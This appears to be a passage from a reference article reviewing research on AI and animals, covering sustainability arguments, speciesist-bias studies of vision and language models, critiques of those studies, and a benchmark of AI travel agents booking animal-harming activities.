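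Bossert (2023), in *Benefitting Nonhuman Animals with AI*, replied that we should also explore how AI can help animals live good lives, not only avoid harming them. Coghlan and Parker agreed that benefits deserve more attention but defended starting with harms. They argued that a technology company may have no particular duty to improve animals' lives but normally has a duty not to make them worse. Their other reasons were that regulators increasingly work by assessing risks, so a list of harms is easier for them to use, and that too much talk of benefits could encourage people to deploy more AI without looking closely at what it does.

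That last concern applies to farm monitoring, which its makers often promote as good for animals. But Bossert's standard need not make us more lenient towards farms. If the aim is a good life for a sow, a camera that catches her infections early provides only a small part of it. *Seen but overlooked*, a January 2026 article on AI in animal science, suggests that researchers ask whether each new tool benefits animals and, if it doesn't, what would have to change.

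### Thin and thick sustainability

Some philosophers want to reserve the word "sustainable" for AI systems that pass a stricter test. They ask whether a system serves environmental goals, whether it serves social goals, and whether its makers build and run it without serious environmental damage and without exploiting people. A system that does well on only some of these four criteria has "thin" sustainability, while one that does well on all that apply has "thick" sustainability. These philosophers accept that there may be no current system with thick sustainability.

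By this standard, a camera that protects elephants is only thinly sustainable until someone has also checked its supply chain and its makers' working conditions. Applying the standard would correct Bossert and Hagendorff's neglect of mines and data centres. But the philosophers who proposed it define social progress in terms of human lives, so a clean, well-run system for monitoring pigs could in principle pass all four parts unless we also ask in each part what happens to animals.

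Thick sustainability is less helpful for choosing between imperfect options. A city deciding between self-driving taxis and self-driving buses learns little if neither qualifies. Bossert and Hagendorff's more tentative verdicts at least give it a reason to choose the buses.

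## How does the paper relate to Hagendorff's research on speciesist bias in AI?

Bossert and Hagendorff's paper on sustainable AI belongs to a series of studies, most of which examine speciesist bias, a pattern in an AI system's data or outputs that devalues animals, or some species of them, because of their species. Those studies are about what AI systems learn about animals and repeat in their outputs, while the sustainability paper is about what people use AI to do to animals.

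An AI system can be unsustainable without having speciesist bias, and vice versa. Suppose a company uses a language model with no speciesist bias to schedule feeding and slaughter on a factory farm. Bossert and Hagendorff would still call this use unsustainable, because the farm treats its pigs as products. Conversely, a camera that helps rangers protect elephants may use a vision model with speciesist bias, such as one trained to recognize lobsters from pictures of restaurant meals.

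The series began with *Animals and AI. The role of animals in AI research and application* (2021), in which Bossert and Hagendorff collected examples of AI affecting animals, from factory farming to brain experiments meant to inspire better neural networks. It mentioned biased algorithms only briefly. In 2022, the two made bias their main subject in a study with Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse. The 2023 sustainability paper cites both works as evidence that AI can harm animals, but its argument from justice doesn't depend on them, so its case against farm AI would be just as strong if the bias findings were wrong.

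### What the 2022 study found

The four researchers began with ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled internet photographs used to train many vision models. It shows cows, pigs and chickens mostly outdoors, although most of these animals live in factory farms. Its "food fish" category is full of anglers' trophy photos.

To find out whether this affects vision models, they collected 400 images of hens and pigs, with 100 of each animal in free-range conditions and 100 of each in factory farms. They tested five models trained on ImageNet, and all five recognised the animals less accurately in factory farms. Vision Transformer made few errors in either setting, but the other four had accuracy gaps of 21 to 46%.

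For language, they examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. In an embedding called GloVe, words for farm animals were mostly closer to words such as "ugly", "primitive" and "hate", while words for dogs, cats and parrots were closer to "cute" and "love". In another, Word2Vec, words for humans were closest to 20 favourable adjectives, such as "friendly" and "brave", followed by words for other animals and then words for farmed animals.

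They also asked GPT-3, then the most famous language model, what various animals were "good for". The more a species counts as a farm animal in the West, the more GPT-3's answers involved violence against it. But the researchers first showed GPT-3 four sample answers, and the one for sheep included "meat" while the one for parrots did not, so GPT-3 may partly have been continuing their pattern. They also found bias in a second test, in which they paired a farmed animal with another animal and asked questions that the text gave no basis for answering. Delphi, a research system built to make moral judgements, also gave speciesist answers to phrases such as "killing a cat" and "killing a pig".

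Hagendorff and his co-authors could not test the recommender systems behind search engines and online shops, because companies keep them secret. They assumed that a search for animal charities would mostly bring up organisations for pets.

These findings concern GPT-3 and Delphi, which are long out of date. The image results also show that reducing bias can conflict with reducing harm. Training vision models on more photographs of caged hens could reduce the bias, but it would also make the models more useful for monitoring caged hens. The effect may be small, because developers of farm systems already train them on pictures from farms.

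### Arandelovic's objections

In *Apropos of “Speciesist bias in AI”*, the computer-vision researcher Arandelovic (2023) accused the four of prejudging what they set out to show. They published a reply later that year.

He offered a simpler explanation for the image results. Outdoors, most light comes from the sun, while a barn has several lamps and light reflecting off the walls. Barn photographs may also be more cluttered, with more of each animal hidden. If these photographs are harder for a model to interpret, lower accuracy on them is not evidence of speciesism. He added that the most sophisticated of the five models showed almost no gap in accuracy, as one would expect if the difficulty were technical.

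The four replied that a bias can matter whatever its cause. For example, face recognition works less well on Black people, and engineers should fix this even if it is partly due to how cameras capture light. Knowing the cause only makes the bias easier to fix.

This reply is right about faces, but it partly concedes the objection. The original study blamed unrepresentative training data, and the researchers had not ruled out poor lighting. The comparison is also imperfect. When a system misidentifies a face, the police may arrest the wrong person, but a hen is no worse off if a vision model fails to recognise her. Any harm to her would have to be indirect, through people who see idealised pictures of farms and keep buying eggs. That is plausible, but the 2022 study did not measure any effect on people.

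Arandelovic also mocked the complaint that image collections show farming as nicer than it is. He wrote that they also leave out people defecating and torturing each other, and nobody calls that a bias against humans. The four answered that leaving out torture does not make anyone less willing to oppose it, whereas rosy pictures of farms help hide a problem that shoppers pay for.

He next objected that calling one person cute does not mean that another person's suffering matters less, and that people have bred pets to be cute for thousands of years. He also cited a review which found that most stereotypes researchers have studied are roughly accurate and have little influence once people know something about the individual. The four replied that they had tested many words besides "cute", and that consistently praising one group can feed a belief in its superiority, as when people call white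 men geniuses and rarely anyone else. Their best answer was that people who buy bacon know nothing about the individual pig, so such knowledge can't weaken the influence of the stereotype.

Finally, Arandelovic rejected the idea that using animals as a "means to an end" must be wrong. He saw no inherent suffering in taking wool from a sheep, or even in killing an animal, since a dead animal feels nothing. The four pointed out that they had used the phrase to criticise their own prompt. They agreed that one could imagine harmless wool, but replied that workers on real farms injure sheep while shearing them and cut skin from around the anus, often without pain relief. Animals also feel fear and pain before they die. This answers him about existing farms. They also mentioned the separate question of whether a painless death would wrong an animal, but did not settle it.

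### What newer language models do

Few researchers in language technology had taken up the subject by then. For *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2024) searched the field's main archive of papers in January 2024 and found 2,380 results for "racism", 1,690 for "sexism" and five for "speciesism". None of the five was a study of bias against animals. They also counted 22 paper titles with expressions they considered harmful to animals, such as "killing two birds with one stone". These titles are weak evidence of bias, since people who use such idioms may still treat animals kindly.

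*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study in Hagendorff's series. Its four authors include Hagendorff but not Bossert. The study has three parts.

For the first part, they built SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 first-person statements, such as one about loving a new pigskin jacket. A language model wrote the statements and three people checked them. More than half concern meat, and none concern cats or dogs. The researchers asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. They labelled statements about fur wrong most often (49%) and those about meat least often (28%), which resembles attitudes in Western societies.

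The 86% is weak evidence that models can recognise speciesism, because every statement in the set is speciesist by the researchers' standards. A model that answered "speciesist" to everything would score 100%. To show that models can recognise the difference, the researchers would also have needed to include harmless statements about animals.

In the second part, they gave seven models tests that psychologists had already used on people. On one, a questionnaire that measures speciesist attitudes from 1 to 7, the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while Americans had averaged about 3.6. But when they could save only one of two sinking boats, the models nearly always chose a single human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. Adults had shown a weaker preference for humans, and children a much weaker one.

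A third test may help reconcile these results. A human and a chimpanzee are dying, and there is medicine for only one. When the two were described as equally intelligent, every model was indifferent, whereas people still favoured the human. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species, and save the human in the boat because they assume humans have more of it. They also acknowledge that the models may have given intelligence so much weight only because the question mentioned it, and that the questionnaires were probably in their training data.

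If this explanation is right, a model could be free of speciesism in the strict sense and still give Bossert and Hagendorff reason to worry. They hold that a being's ability to reason doesn't affect whether we owe it justice. A model could use a being's intelligence to break ties in emergencies without contradicting them, but not to decide whose interests count at all, because that would exclude both pigs and babies.

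In the third part, the researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models went along with the prompt 59.4% of the time on average. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they objected or refused about 95% of the time. They also offered justifications for violence in 19.4% of their answers about farmed animals, compared with 0.6% of those about the other animals. Gemini 1.5 Pro was a large exception, objecting to 71.1% of the prompts about farmed animals.

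### Is it biased to accept meat-eating?

Most people eat meat and see nothing wrong with it, so one could argue that a model that declines to condemn eating meat is being neutral, and that a company should not use its product to preach to millions of customers. AI companies do ask their models for restraint on some subjects. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, Anthropic's document on the character it wants for its Claude models calls for professional reserve on contested political and social questions.

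The advocacy group Animal Ethics replies that leaving animals out is itself a moral choice. In *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings*, it argues that whoever decides which beings matter also decides which harms a system will avoid or overlook. That is true, but it doesn't follow that a model has to take the group's side whenever someone mentions food.

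SpeciesismBench cannot settle whether the models are biased, because it offered them only two moral verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", neither of which is neutral. The researchers would have recorded a neutral answer, that people disagree, as a refusal. The low rate of condemnation therefore shows that the models do not share the researchers' ethics when forced to choose. Calling this a bias assumes that the researchers are right about animals. They may well be, but the benchmark provides no argument for their view.

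The difference between pigs and dogs is better evidence. A model that was neutral about killing animals for food would discuss both or decline both, or at least give a reason for treating them differently. One possible reason is that many countries legally restrict killing dogs for meat. But this doesn't explain why the law protects dogs and not pigs, when both can suffer.

Models that stay neutral about ethics should still be clear about facts. In the third part of the study, the models used euphemisms in 53.8% of their answers about farmed animals, compared with 22.2% of their answers about other animals. A model can let users decide whether to eat pork and still describe plainly how farmers keep and kill pigs.

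### When the model makes the booking

Questionnaires only show how a model answers, but AI agents also carry out tasks with tools such as search and payment. Studying what agents do brings the bias research closer to the sustainability paper. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as travel agents. A user asks for an exciting experience in a city without mentioning animals, and the model searches a list of six to eight options and buys one. In Seville, it can book a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, or one of five activities that harm no animals, such as a flamenco show.

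The researchers wrote 13 such scenarios and varied the prices, ratings and order of the options. On average, 65% of the options avoided exploiting animals, so an agent choosing at random would score 65%. None of the ten models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest with 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored only 19%.

The baseline does not show that most models are worse than indifferent to animals, because Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made a harmful option the best match for each request. An agent that cared nothing for animals and gave users what they asked for would pick that option nearly every time and score close to zero. By that standard, even a score of 19% might reflect some concern for animals, or just imperfect matching. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to find out what human travel agents would book. Until then, the test shows that models often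 book harmful activities, but not how much of this is due to bias.

The differences between scenarios are more revealing. The models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid activities more often when animal welfare made up a larger share of the public discussion about them. The pattern is rough because there were only 13 scenarios, but it suggests that models learn to recognize the kinds of cruelty people argue about and miss those people take for granted.

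The researchers then told the models that they worked for a travel company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, without saying which options to avoid. Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and by 48 on average. The models may have been reasoning about welfare or merely following the company's stated preference. Either way, a company that wants its agent to stop booking bullfights can mostly achieve this by adding a few sentences to the instructions.

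Hagendorff's two lines of research meet in the case of an AI agent that sells bullfight tickets. Bossert and Hagendorff reject AI that perpetuates the exploitation of animals for entertainment, and such an agent does so in a small way. Bias in its model directly affects what happens to animals, and reducing that bias would make this use of AI more sustainable by their standard. The same is not true of AI used in a slaughterhouse, where there is no harmless option to choose.

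### Animals in AI alignment

Brazilek and colleagues think their test could have a role in European regulation. They write that the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI lists "risk to non-human welfare" as a systemic risk, the category for the gravest dangers. But according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the final version identifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyber attacks; and manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. Animal welfare is not one of them, so Brazilek and colleagues overstate its standing, even if the code mentions it among other harms to consider. One stated aim of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is to promote "human-centric" AI.

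Companies' own rules leave more room for animals, at least in principle. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it generally prefers to give its models good values and judgement over strict rules. A model with good judgement might notice a bull's suffering without a rule about bulls, but that also depends on whose interests the model learns to weigh. A critic in *Lawfare* interprets the document's values, such as privacy and self-determination, as treating the autonomous, rational individual as the basic unit of moral concern, which is close to the view of justice that Bossert and Hagendorff reject. Those values do not, however, forbid a model to care about animals.

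Tse, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Alignment* that we should prevent harm to animals when doing so does not involve significant costs, and that this gives us strong moral reasons to consider animals when we align AI systems. Someone who thinks a pig matters far less than a person can accept this principle. It also requires less than the argument from justice. It would support steering a tourist towards the flamenco show, but a pig farmer could reply that closing the farm is a very significant cost.

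It is harder to say what an animal-aligned AI should aim for. The forum essay *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* describes future systems that could offer us meat grown from cells, animal bodies without brains, or conscious animals engineered to enjoy life in a factory farm. A system trained only to reduce suffering might approve of all three. Bossert and Hagendorff would probably object to the last, because the farmer would still treat a being with a claim to justice as something to sell.

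In their 2023 paper, Bossert and Hagendorff object that alignment research amplifies only human interests. They grant that animals cannot interact with AI systems as people do. A hen cannot rate a chatbot's answers, so people have to choose to include concern for her. Jotautaitė and colleagues found little sign that this concern develops by itself as models improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 30% of the speciesist statements as wrong, but its successors 3.7 and 4 did so for only 19% and 21%. The researchers call results like these weak evidence against the assumption that aligning AI more closely with human interests also aligns it with those of animals. Human and animal interests can conflict outright on a farm. A system that does exactly what a pig farmer wants is well aligned in the usual sense, but Bossert and Hagendorff would still call its use unsustainable.
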